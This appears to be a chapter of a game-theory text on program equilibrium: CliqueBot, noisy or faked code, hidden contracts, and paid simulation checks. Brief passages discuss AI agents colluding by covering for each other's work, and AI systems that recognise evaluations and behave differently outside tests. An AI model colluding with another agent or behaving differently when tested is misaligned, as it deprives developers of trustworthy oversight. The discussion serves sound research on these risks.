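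In an experiment by Fischer and colleagues, 60 people bargained over 100 points, in pairs that changed from round to round. The first mover made a demand, which the second mover learned with a known probability. Second movers who learned the demand could accept or reject it. Those who did not learn it had to make their own demand, and both players got nothing if the two demands added up to more than 100. The theory predicted that the first mover's demand would rise from about 53 to 91 as the probability rose from 10% to 90%, but the average demand rose only from 50 to 59. Even at 90%, second movers rejected 22% of the demands they saw, so first movers had reason to ask for less than the theory predicted.

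### Why a program acts on a noisy reading

Unlike the follower in Bagwell's model, who can disregard the report, a submitted program has to act on its reading. Suppose Rose and Bill both submit the Harm program, and Rose's program misreads Bill's as different. If Rose could intervene, she might reason that Bill surely submitted the same program, so the reading must be wrong and there is nobody to punish. But if she dismissed every such reading, Bill could submit an unconditional defector without being punished. Because her program plays Harm whenever it reads a mismatch, Bill cannot rely on her to dismiss the reading.

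Rose could instead submit a program that ignores its reading of Bill's program. A follower in Bagwell's game can ignore the report without the leader finding out, but Rose's decision changes the text of her program, which Bill's program reads. She will usually lose his cooperation, unless his program misreads hers too.

Errors still reduce what the players earn, and enough of them make it worthwhile to defect.

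### How many errors cooperation can survive

A *false alarm* occurs when a program reads a matching program as different, and a *miss* occurs when it reads a different program as matching. Let *a* be the probability of a false alarm and *m* that of a miss. The two programs make these errors independently.

If Rose and Bill both submit CliqueBot, each program cooperates with probability 1 − *a*. With the payoffs from the cap story, Bill gains 3 when Rose's program cooperates and loses 1 when his own does. He therefore earns 3(1 − *a*) − (1 − *a*), or 2(1 − *a*), on average. If he submits an unconditional defector instead, Rose's CliqueBot cooperates only when it misses the difference, so he earns 3*m*. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium if

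2(1 − *a*) ≥ 3*m*.

If CliqueBot misses all differences equally often, no other program does better than the unconditional defector, because defecting is dominant once Rose's action no longer depends on what Bill submits. If both error rates equal *e*, the condition becomes 2 − 2*e* ≥ 3*e*, so cooperation holds at error rates of up to 40%.

| Error rate | Each player earns with two CliqueBots | A defector earns against CliqueBot | Chance that both CliqueBots cooperate |
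|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 0.03 | 98% |
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.30 | 81% |
| 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 36% |

At the 40% limit, neither player wants to submit a different program, although both programs cooperate only about a third of the time.

Without misses, a defector gets nothing, so the equilibrium survives any rate of false alarms, though false alarms waste opportunities to cooperate. Misses give a defector something to gain, and if the miss rate *m* exceeds 2/3, two CliqueBots are no longer in equilibrium even without false alarms.

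This limit is looser than the condition *d* − *p* ≥ 1/3 from the discussion of deterrence, where Rose's side defects with probability *d* after a mismatch and *p* after a match. Substituting 1 − *m* for *d* and *a* for *p* gives *a* + *m* ≤ 2/3, so equal error rates can be at most 1/3. In that calculation, Bill's program always recognised a match, whereas here it sometimes misreads Rose's program and defects, which spares him what he would lose by cooperating.

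For other payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

(1 − *a*)²R + *a*(1 − *a*)(T + S) + *a*²P ≥ *m*T + (1 − *m*)P.

The left side averages over the four combinations of readings that two CliqueBots can make, and the right side is what an unconditional defector earns.

A harsher punishment makes cooperation more vulnerable to false alarms. If both players submit the Harm program, each earns 2 − 11*a* + 6*a*² on average, while an unconditional defector earns 5*m* − 2. Without false alarms, Harm deters defection at miss rates up to 80%, compared with 67% for CliqueBot. But if the two error rates are equal, Harm deters defection only up to about 28%, compared with 40% for CliqueBot. With 10% false alarms, the players earn 0.96 each, about half of what two CliqueBots would earn. When false alarms exceed about 20%, both players would do better under mutual defection, even if neither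 can gain by changing programs alone.

All these limits assume that a deviator does not try to disguise their program. CliqueBot may easily distinguish itself from a two-line program that always defects, yet miss a single changed instruction in a copy of its own source code. A deviator who can choose what to change will make the changes CliqueBot is most likely to miss.

### Similarity instead of an exact match

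A program can also be made less sensitive to small differences in the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues describe a model that Oesterheld and others introduced in 2023, in which each program receives only a number that measures how similar the two programs are, not the other program's text. Each program uses this number to set the probability of each action.

A simple rule of this kind is to cooperate if the difference between the programs is below a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff causes more false alarms, in which the program defects against a copy of itself, and raising it causes more misses, in which the program cooperates with a defector. Suppose noise makes the measured difference between two copies of a program equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and the difference between the program and an unconditional defector anywhere from 6 to 16. A cutoff of 6 avoids all misses but produces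 40% false alarms, so two copies earn 1.2 each. A cutoff of 10 avoids all false alarms but misses 40% of defectors, so two copies earn 2 each and a defector earns only 1.2.

The lenient cutoff is better because misses do no harm as long as nobody defects. The players can let many defectors through, provided they catch enough to make defecting unattractive. In this example, the cutoff could rise to about 12.7 before a defector earned as much as a cooperator, though the players gain nothing by raising it above 10.

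### Programs that act on beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues give each program a different kind of partial information, a *belief*, which lists the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. Their library contains eight programs, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, and the proof-searching programs DUPOC and CUPOD. The payoffs are the same as in the cap story.

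Each program works out how it would act against every program on the list if the opponent's identity were certain. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called *caution*. Suppose DUPOC receives a belief that gives probability 0.5 to another DUPOC, 0.3 to the unconditional cooperator and 0.2 to the unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8. It cooperates if caution is 0.8 and defects if caution is 0.9.

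With exact information, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but if it has only a belief about the other program's code, it can mistake a defecting program for a different one and cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues measure *transparency* as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At 0, the information reveals nothing about the opponent, and at 1, it identifies the exact program. They blur this information in two ways. In the behavioural version, programs are close if they act alike against most opponents. In the syntactic version, they are close if few edits would turn one program's code into the other's.

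They computed the equilibria for 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. They also simulated populations using *replicator dynamics*, a model in which programs that earn more than average become more common. The simulations show which equilibrium a population might reach when several are possible.

With full transparency, the game among the eight programs has equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with constant defection, and one equilibrium in which both programs cooperate with probability 11/18. Every simulated population reached full cooperation. In some, only DUPOC survived, but in most it coexisted with the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot, since all three cooperate with one another. Every fully cooperative equilibrium gives DUPOC a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them.

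Cooperation collapsed abruptly when Duclaux and colleagues lowered transparency. With caution at 0.8 and behavioural information, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at a transparency of 0.48, and every simulated population reached it. At 0.47, every equilibrium led to mutual defection.

The threshold depends on how cautious the programs are. At caution 0.5, full cooperation needs a transparency of 0.14 with behavioural information and 0.07 with syntactic information. The threshold rises as caution increases further. At caution 1, a program defects if there is any chance that it faces an opponent it would not cooperate with, and full cooperation requires full transparency in both versions. Extreme caution, like a strict cutoff on similarity, protects a program against defectors but also makes it defect against programs that would have cooperated.

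The low thresholds are less surprising when expressed as error rates. Suppose a reader has to tell two equally likely programs apart, and uncertainty is measured by entropy, the standard measure in information theory. A reader who is wrong 40% of the time removes only 3% of the uncertainty. One who removes 7% to 14% is wrong roughly 35% to 28% of the time, and one who removes 48% is wrong about 12% of the time. The experiments involve eight programs rather than two, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

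Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency in the behavioural version, where they cycled without settling. The single sharp threshold also relies on an assumption about the outcomes when DUPOC plays two other programs, DBot and EBot. What those outcomes are depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no single threshold separates cooperation from defection.

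These thresholds interest Duclaux and colleagues because developers may use AI agents to check one another's work. Two agents that cover for each other are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma sense, but the developer would see this as collusion. To prevent it, the developer would try to keep transparency between the agents below the threshold.

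## Faked and misreported code

Reading errors do more damage when a player causes them on purpose. A player who wants to defect against a cooperating program can mislead it with *faked code*, which is written to look cooperative but acts differently, or with *misreported code*, which is shown to the other side in place of the code actually submitted.

Howard's suggestion that programs compare only the parts that handle the prisoner's dilemma makes faking possible. If Rose submits such a program, Bill can copy the part it checks and add an instruction elsewhere that changes the final output to "defect". Rose's program reads Bill's true text, finds the matching part and cooperates, so he gets 3 and she gets −1. The divorce lawyers described by Kalai and colleagues could be fooled in the same way. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other because each knows the other's type, so a tough lawyer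 who passed for a flexible one would earn the client 3.

Bill misreports his code if he submits an unconditional defector but gives Rose's program the text of CliqueBot. Her program can compare every character and still cooperate. A more thorough reader can detect faked code, but detecting misreported code requires a separate check that the text shown is the text submitted. Tennenholtz's model rules out misreporting because the computer that receives the programs also passes on their texts. CliqueBot rules out faking because it compares the whole text.

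### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues identify a condition under which conditional programs achieve nothing. In their model, each program receives a signal about its opponent, such as the beliefs described in the previous section, and the signal depends only on which program the opponent submitted. Bill has *undetectable deviations* if he can always change what his program does without changing the signal about it. More exactly, for every program he might submit, every signal it might receive and every action, there must be another program that

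1. produces the same signal for Rose's program as the original does, and
2. plays the chosen action when it receives the given signal.

The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game.

To see why, take two programs in equilibrium and suppose that Rose's plays action *a* and Bill's plays *b*. Let *x* be Bill's best reply to *a*. He can submit a program that looks the same to Rose's program but plays *x* on the signal his current program receives. Her program receives the same signal as before, so it still plays *a*, and Bill gets whatever *x* earns against *a*. In equilibrium this can't be more than he was already getting, so *b* must be a best reply to *a*. By the same argument, *a* is a best reply to *b*, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.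 Conversely, as in the ordinary program game, the players can reach any Nash equilibrium of the original game with programs that always play its actions.

In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection remains. Adding a Harm clause doesn't help, because the clause can't respond to a change that doesn't affect the signal. Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that an extra signal can improve an employment contract if and only if it adds information about what the employee did.

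If only Bill has undetectable deviations, his action must be a best reply to Rose's, but hers need not be a best reply to his. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Bill therefore defects, and Rose does too, because submitting an unconditional defector guarantees her at least 0. With Harm available, Bill can do better by using the program described earlier, which threatens Harm unless Rose submits an unconditional cooperator. This earns him 3. He can extort her because his program reads hers, while she can't make her program respond to what his does.

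For deviations to be undetectable, every group of programs that look alike to Rose must contain at least one program for each action, since a program can't play two actions on the same signal. Each group gives one signal, so the number of signals times the number of actions can't exceed the number of programs. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four signals. If each program reads the other's exact text, there are eight signals, which would require sixteen programs. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that deviations are undetectable. Eight programs might form four pairs of look-alikes, but if both programs in one pair always cooperate, a player who submits either of them can't switch to defection unnoticed.

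In the paper's black-box testing example, Rose can't read Bill's program but can run it on test inputs. Bill can change what it does on every other input without her noticing. If she tests it against ten sample opponents and then submits an eleventh program, his program can cooperate with all ten and defect against hers. Testing deters him only if his program can't distinguish the real game from a test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI developers face this problem with systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

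An unchecked statement about one's own code is the extreme case. Bill can say "I submitted CliqueBot" whatever program he submits, so he can always switch to one that defects without changing his statement. If both players have only such statements to rely on, the theorem applies even if the statements include complete source code.

### The secret handshake

Signals that anyone can copy may still help when a game has several equilibria. *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson, considers populations whose members inherit their behaviour instead of choosing it. It covers games with more than one *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which a small group of mutants normally can't displace once everyone follows it. Robson introduces a mutant that carries a signal that doesn't itself reduce fitness, and that acts differently towards opponents with the same signal.

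For example, suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. A population that always chooses B is stuck, because a lone A player earns 0. Now suppose some mutants give a signal, choose A with anyone who gives the same signal, and choose B with everyone else. They earn 1 against the old population and 2 against each other, so they spread. An imitator that gives the signal but still chooses B gains nothing, because it earns 0 when it meets one of these mutants.

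In the prisoner's dilemma, imitators do gain. Mutants that signal and cooperate only with others that signal can invade a population of defectors, since they earn 0 against defectors and 2 against each other. But an imitator that signals and then defects earns 3 against such a mutant, while the mutant gets −1. A secret handshake can move a population from a bad equilibrium to a better one, but the prisoner's dilemma has no equilibrium better than mutual defection.

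### A population of look-alikes

Suppose every program in a large population looks like CliqueBot, but only a share μ is genuine and the rest are fakers that always defect. Programs meet at random, and a genuine program cooperates with anything that looks like itself. It earns 2 with probability μ and −1 otherwise, or 2μ − (1 − μ) = 3μ − 1 on average. A faker earns 3μ on average. An open defector, which doesn't look like CliqueBot, would earn 0 because every program would defect against it.

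| Share of genuine programs | Genuine program earns | Faker earns | Open defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 33% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

A genuine program earns more than an open defector when μ is above 1/3, but it always earns 1 less than a faker. If programs that earn more become more common, the fakers take over and end up defecting against one another, earning 0 each. Open defectors could not take over this way, because genuine programs recognise them and defect against them.

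If disguising a program reduces its payoff by *k*, a faker earns 3μ − *k*, and genuine programs do better only if *k* is greater than 1. A faker gets 3 from a genuine program, where another genuine program would get 2, so *k* has to offset only the difference of 1 rather than the whole 3. Defecting instead of cooperating against a faker also gains 1, so the required *k* does not depend on μ.

For other payoffs, genuine and faked programs can coexist. The advantage of faking is μ(T − R) + (1 − μ)(P − S), where μ is the share of genuine programs. This comes to 1 + μ if T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose faking also lowers a program's payoff by 1.5. Fakers then earn more than genuine programs and spread when more than half the population is genuine, but earn less and decline when less than half is. The population therefore settles at an even mixture, in which each program earns 1.5 on average,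 while an open defector would earn 1.

### Translucent agents

Gauthier faced the same problem with people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with those they take to be like-minded, with *straightforward maximisers*, who always choose the larger payoff. Constrained maximisers would find each other and do better if everyone's disposition were visible, while straightforward maximisers would do better if dispositions were hidden. Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

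Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. A straightforward maximiser deceives a constrained one with probability *q*. With the payoffs from the cap story, a constrained maximiser earns 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* on average and a straightforward one earns 3*rq*. Being constrained pays if

*p*/*q* > 3/2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

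If almost everyone is constrained, *p* must be more than 1.5 times *q*. The required ratio rises to 2 if half the population is constrained and to 3 if only a quarter is. In the population of look-alikes, *p* and *q* are both 1, so their ratio is too low for any mixture. If constrained maximisers always recognise each other and make up nearly the whole population, they can tolerate missing up to two thirds of the cheats. The same limit applies to two CliqueBots without false alarms.

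Gauthier's condition takes *q* as given, but cheats have a reason to raise it by improving their disguise. The economist Robert Frank took up this problem in a 1987 paper on whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. A conscience helps its owner find honest partners only if others can detect it, for example from a tendency to blush. Honest people would lose out if cheats could copy such signs perfectly and without effort, but both honest people and cheats can survive if the copying is imperfect.

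Fakers and genuine programs can also coexist if checking an opponent lowers a program's payoff. Suppose a genuine program can give up *c* to learn whether its opponent is a faker. Checking saves it 1 only if the opponent is a faker, so it is worthwhile only if the share of fakers is greater than *c*. When fakers are rarer than that, no program checks, and faking earns more than cooperating. With *c* = 0.1, faking, checking and cooperating without checking all earn 1.7 when 10% of the programs are fakers and about 37% of the genuine ones check. A small *c* keeps the number of fakers down but doesn't eliminate them, because without any fakers there would be no reason to check.

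### Agents with secret instructions

Someone who hires an agent under a secret contract is in much the same position as a player whose program nobody can read. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that such contracts can't serve as commitments in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes. The other side can't respond to a contract it doesn't see, so the person who writes it has no reason to make the agent do anything but play a best reply.

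Katz's result assumes that everyone knows some contract can solve the usual problems of employing an agent, and that the agent and the employer value income and effort in the same way. Without these conditions, employers may have to add clauses to motivate the agent or share risk. Such clauses can commit the agent as a side effect, and the other side can expect them without seeing them.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations in which a hidden agent does help. Their result differs from Katz's because they consider different equilibria. Katz compares all Nash outcomes with and without agents. Subgame perfection excludes some of these outcomes because they depend on empty threats, and a binding contract with an agent can restore them even if nobody else sees the contract.

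*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes a bargaining game in which Rose makes Bill either a low offer, worth 5 to her and 1 to him, or a high offer, worth 1 to her and 5 to him. If Bill rejects either offer, both get 0. He would accept any offer, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium Rose makes the low one. In another Nash equilibrium, Bill plans to reject a low offer, so Rose makes the high one.

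Bill can now hire an agent at a small cost. A tough contract pays the agent for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and a weak contract pays for accepting either. Rose can see whether Bill has hired an agent but not which contract he used. A low offer earns her 5 if the contract is weak and 0 if it is tough, while a high offer earns her 1 either way. She therefore makes the high offer if she thinks the probability of a tough contract is above 4/5.

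This produces two kinds of equilibrium. In one, Rose would assume that any agent probably had a weak contract, so Bill doesn't hire one and she makes the low offer. In the other, Bill hires an agent with a tough contract, and Rose expects this and makes the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider the second more plausible because Bill would never pay an agent with a weak contract to accept a low offer he could accept himself. So if Rose sees an agent, she should conclude that the contract is tough. Game theorists call this kind of inference from an earlier choice *forward induction*.

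Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, state the general result that unobserved contracts can support all the Nash outcomes of the original game and no others, as long as the parties can't renegotiate. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) extends this to games where both players can sign contracts, for Nash outcomes that give both more than their individually rational payoffs.

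A hidden commitment can therefore support a threat that the other side already expects, since Bill loses nothing by keeping the threat in the contract if it works. It can't support CliqueBot's promise, because Bill would gain 1 by secretly leaving out the clause that makes him cooperate, and Rose knows this. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash outcome, so a secret contract can't support any other.

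Fershtman and Kalai find that the benefit of hidden delegation also depends on whether the agent receives incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the delegation. A program is a set of instructions, and a hidden instruction to reject low offers gains Bill nothing if Rose makes a high offer and loses him 1 if she makes a low one by mistake. If he thinks such a mistake is possible, he does better to submit a program that accepts every offer, and Rose can work this out.

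*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an experiment in which players could use delegates in a bargaining game of this kind. Responders with unobserved delegates ended up with a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegates to be more willing to accept low offers. These proposers seem to have assumed that the delegates had weak contracts.

People also lie about whether they used an agent. In the experiment in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could let a third party decide how to divide the money, or decide themselves and blame the third party. Responders couldn't check who had decided. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it.

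### Paying to check

A player who doubts a statement about a program may be able to check it by running the program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can do this at a cost. In its main example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, including all her savings. The table lists Alice's payoff first, in thousands of dollars.

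| | Company cooperates | Company defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice walks out if she can't check what the system will do. Suppose the company shares the source code, and she can hire a programmer for $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and find out. Suppose also that the system can't detect the sandbox, or at least can't change its behavior in response.

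If Alice always checked, the company would always cooperate. But then she would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, which would tempt it to defect. In the equilibrium that makes use of the check, both sides therefore randomise:

- The company defects with probability *d*. A check costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 when the company defects, so she is indifferent between checking and trusting blindly if 100*d* = 7, which gives *d* = 7%.
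- Alice trusts blindly with probability *t* and checks otherwise. The company gets 25 by cooperating and 150*t* by defecting, so it is indifferent if *t* = 1/6. Alice therefore checks with probability 5/6.

The company earns $25,000 on average. Alice earns 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250. Both do better than if she had walked out, although she still loses her savings in about 1% of cases, when the company defects and she hasn't checked.

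If the check becomes cheaper, Alice still checks with probability 5/6, because the company's payoffs determine how often she checks. The company's rate of defection falls in proportion to the cost of the check, so at $1,000 it would defect 1% of the time. Above $20,000, checking would no longer be worthwhile. Below that price, the old outcome remains possible. With a $7,000 check, Alice still walks out without checking if she expects the company to defect at least 72% of the time.

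Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in a large class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle, there can be an equilibrium that is better for both players if simulating the other player takes few resources. Simulation would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because they assume that the player who simulates then plays a best reply, and Rose's best reply is to defect whatever she learns about Bill's program. She would need a binding promise to cooperate with a program that passed her check. Alice needs no such promise, because she already wants to trust a cooperative system and walk out on a dishonest one.

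Simulation can also destroy cooperation. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each. One of them then protects their profit with a four-letter password, which the other could guess to steal the money. A wrong guess leads to jail, so without simulation the other doesn't try. If the potential thief can easily simulate how the partner chooses a password, the partner refuses to start the business because the money would no longer be safe.

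An accurate simulation exposes faked code because it shows what a program does, however harmless its text looks. It doesn't expose misreported code, because simulating a text the other side never submitted doesn't show what its submitted program does. Kovařík and colleagues list fake source code among the limits of their approach, along with code that changes after the other side has shared it. They also compare their model to one by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, in which a player who departs from a plan runs some risk that the other will notice. They describe this as free but unreliable simulation.

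### Programs that randomise

Alice's check reveals the exact action the system will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines a weaker check that reveals only the probability that a program will choose each action. In this version of the game, Alice and Bob each make $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it defects, and a check costs $2,000.

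Bob has no reason to submit a robot that always cooperates. If it cooperates 99% of the time, Alice will see this when she checks and still trust it. He can lower the rate to 83.3%, where trusting the robot earns her 0 on average. She still has no reason to walk out at that point, because she can't recover what she paid for the check. But she won't pay $2,000 for a check that earns her nothing, so she doesn't check, and in the only equilibrium she walks out.

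The weaker check becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Suppose that under partial trust, Alice and Bob each earn $10,000 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. The robot can't tell partial from full trust. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust to full trust. Partial trust is worth less to Bob, so he has a reason not to let the robot's cooperation rate fall below that level.

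In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot with probability 92% and one that always defects with probability 8%. Alice checks about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts him partially without checking. On average, she earns about $3,400 and he about $17,200. Bob defects just often enough to make the check worth its cost, as the company did in the earlier example.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that a check of this kind never helps when the simulated program can see the other player's action before choosing its own. Partial trust works only because the robot can't see how much Alice has trusted it. But the weaker check protects privacy. If a program picks a password at random, a check that reveals only the odds keeps the password secret, so the two business partners could still work together.

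### Disclosing private information

Players may need to learn facts about each other that aren't in their programs. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study games in which each player has private information, such as the strength of an army. Each player submits a device that determines how to act and whom to inform. They assume that disclosure is verifiable, so a player may stay silent but can't disclose anything false.

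In DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibria, a device discloses its owner's information to every player who has submitted the expected device. If someone submits a different one, the others share their information among themselves, keep it from the deviator and carry out a punishment. This secrecy can be essential, because a deviator who knew the others' strengths and weaknesses might escape the worst of the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to.

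Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is weak or strong. Suppose the territory is worth 1, a war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong. War is then worth 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.6 to a strong one. If country 1 thinks there is a 75% chance that country 2 is weak, it earns 0.65 on average by offering 0.2 and only 0.4 by offering 0.6. It therefore offers 0.2, and if country 2 is strong, it goes to war.

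Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspection would also reveal which of its two sites is the weak point, and country 1 could then attack that site. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse inspections even though its rival would believe the results. Country 2 can solve this problem with a conditional device that admits inspectors only if country 1's device is bound to leave the weak point alone and make an agreed offer. For example, an offer of 0.62 to a strong country 2 and 0.22 to a weak one would avoid war and leave everyone better off.

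Without verification, a weak country 2 could claim to be strong and collect 0.62. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a 2013 result by Françoise Forges for devices that can't verify private information. Equilibrium payoffs must then also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that nobody gains by claiming to be a different type. Any settlement that always avoids war must therefore give a weak and a strong country 2 the same share. A strong one accepts no less than 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for country 1. Country 1 would refuse this because it could earn 0.5 on average by always fighting.

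Programs must still be read correctly even when private information can be verified. The devices decide whom to inform by recognising one another. If country 1 could fake or misreport its device, country 2 would admit inspectors from a country that was still free to attack.

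## When the program that runs is not the program that was read

Even if Bill reads the true text of Rose's program without error, Rose could stop that program after it has read his and run another in its place. Careful reading does not protect Bill against this *substituted code*, because the text was accurate when he read it. He needs to know whether Rose can still change her action and, if so, whether she will want to.

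### The override game

Suppose Rose's program runs on her own machine, while Bill's runs somewhere he cannot interfere with it. The program game then has an extra stage:

1. Rose and Bill submit their programs.
2. Each program reads the other's true text and selects an action.
3. Rose sees both texts and either lets her program's action stand or replaces it.
4. The players receive their payoffs.

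In the original program game, the only subgame was the whole game. Here, a new subgame starts at step 3 for every pair of programs, because Rose knows what both players have submitted and has to choose. Subgame perfection requires her to make the best choice in each of these subgames.

Rose gains 1 by overriding her program if it cooperates with a cooperator, nothing if it defects against a defector, and 3 if it plays Harm against a defector. She ends up defecting whatever her program selects. Bill foresees this and submits a program that defects, so both get 0.

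CliqueBot's cooperation clause takes effect whenever two copies meet, so a plan never to override it is not part of a Nash equilibrium, since Rose would gain 1 by changing the plan. A threat of Harm takes effect only if deterrence fails, so a plan never to override it can be part of a Nash equilibrium. The extortionate program from earlier defects against an unconditional cooperator and plays Harm against everything else. If Rose submits it and plans never to override it, Bill's best reply is the unconditional cooperator. This is a Nash equilibrium because Rose never has to play Harm. It is not subgame perfect, because she would override the Harm clause if Bill submitted a defector.

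*Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) makes a similar comparison between two versions of a game. An auctioneer announces a minimum price, an advertiser chooses how to bid, and in one version the auctioneer can then change the minimum. The announcement can be credible because the auctioneer cannot change the minimum or because the auctioneer gains nothing by changing it. The paper calls the second case *endogenous credibility*. CliqueBot's defection clause has endogenous credibility, but its cooperation clause is credible only if Rose cannot override it or has some reason not to.

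### Fines for overriding

Suppose someone detects an override with probability *d* and then fines Rose *F*. Overriding costs her *dF* on average, so a clause holds if *dF* is at least the gain from overriding it. The defection clause holds without any fine. The cooperation clause holds if *dF* ≥ 1, and the Harm clause holds if *dF* ≥ 3. If only one override in ten is detected, the fine has to be at least 10 for cooperation and 30 for Harm.

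If both players can override their programs, the same condition applies to each, because a player gains 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Two CliqueBots are then in equilibrium if both players face an expected fine of at least 1.

An expected fine between 1 and 3 protects cooperation without making extortion possible. Rose would keep CliqueBot's promise, but she would rather pay the fine than play Harm, so if she submitted the extortionate program, Bill could safely reply with an unconditional defector and get 0 instead of −1.

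Bill has good reason to complain if Rose overrides cooperation, because he gets −1 instead of 2, but he would rather keep quiet if she overrides Harm, because he gets 0 instead of −2. A fine for failing to carry out a threat therefore needs an outside observer whom Rose cannot pay to stay silent. Schelling's house buyer had the same difficulty with his bet, because the third party who held it could agree to cancel it.

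Bill also has to know how large the fine is. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a player who makes a promise, waits for the other side to act, and then either keeps the promise or takes a penalty for breaking it. Only that player knows how large the penalty is. In the main example, a company offers investors an interest rate, and if it fails to repay them, a court gives them its assets. With Li's numbers, a company known to have assets of 0.75 can credibly offer 50% interest and earns 0.25. A company known to have 0.24 can credibly offer 20% and earns 0.16. If investors can't see the assets, both companies earn 0.16.

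The stronger company gains nothing from its assets because it cannot keep making the same offer as companies that would default. A company that plans to default cares about attracting a large investment, but not about what rate it promises. One that plans to repay would accept slightly less investment in return for a lower rate. If a company makes that offer, investors should conclude that it intends to repay, provided they attribute a surprising offer only to companies that could gain from making it. This rules out any equilibrium in which strong and weak companies make the same offer and only the strong ones repay, so the remaining terms are those that even the weakest company would honour.

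Li extends the result to penalties that compensate nobody, such as a legal fine on a government agency that fails to pay a supplier. So when players can vary the terms of their promises, a large secret fine may help Rose no more than the smallest fine Bill thinks possible. In the plain program game, she cannot vary the terms, so Bill has to decide based on how likely he thinks it is that the fine is large enough. If he puts that probability at *h*, submitting CliqueBot earns him 2*h* − (1 − *h*), or 3*h* − 1, on average. He does at least as well with CliqueBot as with a defector if *h* is at least 1/3.

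### Accidental failure

Programs can also fail by accident. Suppose each program fails independently with probability *q* and then defects regardless of what it has read. Between two CliqueBots, a failure has the same effect as a false alarm, so each player earns 2(1 − *q*) on average. If Bill submits an unconditional defector instead, Rose's program defects whether it works or fails, and he gets 0. Two CliqueBots therefore remain in equilibrium for any *q* below 1.

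Even programs that fail 90% of the time support some cooperation, worth 0.2 to each player. But if Rose can freely override a program that works perfectly, it supports no cooperation, because she would override it after every match. For Bill, this is the same as a program that fails 100% of the time.

Defecting is a safer default than cooperating for a program that fails. Suppose that, with probability *f*, CliqueBot fails and cooperates. Against an unconditional defector, this has the same effect as a miss, so the equilibrium survives only if *f* is at most 2/3.

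If observers cannot tell an accident from an override, they have to fine both or let Rose pass off her overrides as accidents. Fining both lowers each player's average payoff by a further *qdF*. With a failure rate of 5% and an expected fine of 1, it falls from 1.90 to 1.85.

### A neutral computer

The simplest way to remove the override stage is to have a third party run both programs and carry out the actions they select. The players then have to trust this operator to pass on the true texts, run them unchanged, and refuse bribes. Rose would pay a bribe of up to 1 to have her program's action changed after a match, and the change would reduce Bill's payoff by 3.

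Cryptographers have looked for ways to do without such an operator. Gradwohl and colleagues consider a mediator who draws a lottery and privately tells each player which action to take but, unlike the neutral computer, leaves the decision to the player. They replace the mediator with an exchange of messages that creates no empty threats, provided that the lottery chooses among Nash equilibria and that no other such lottery would be better for both players. This method cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the only Nash equilibrium there is mutual defection.

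### Reproducible builds

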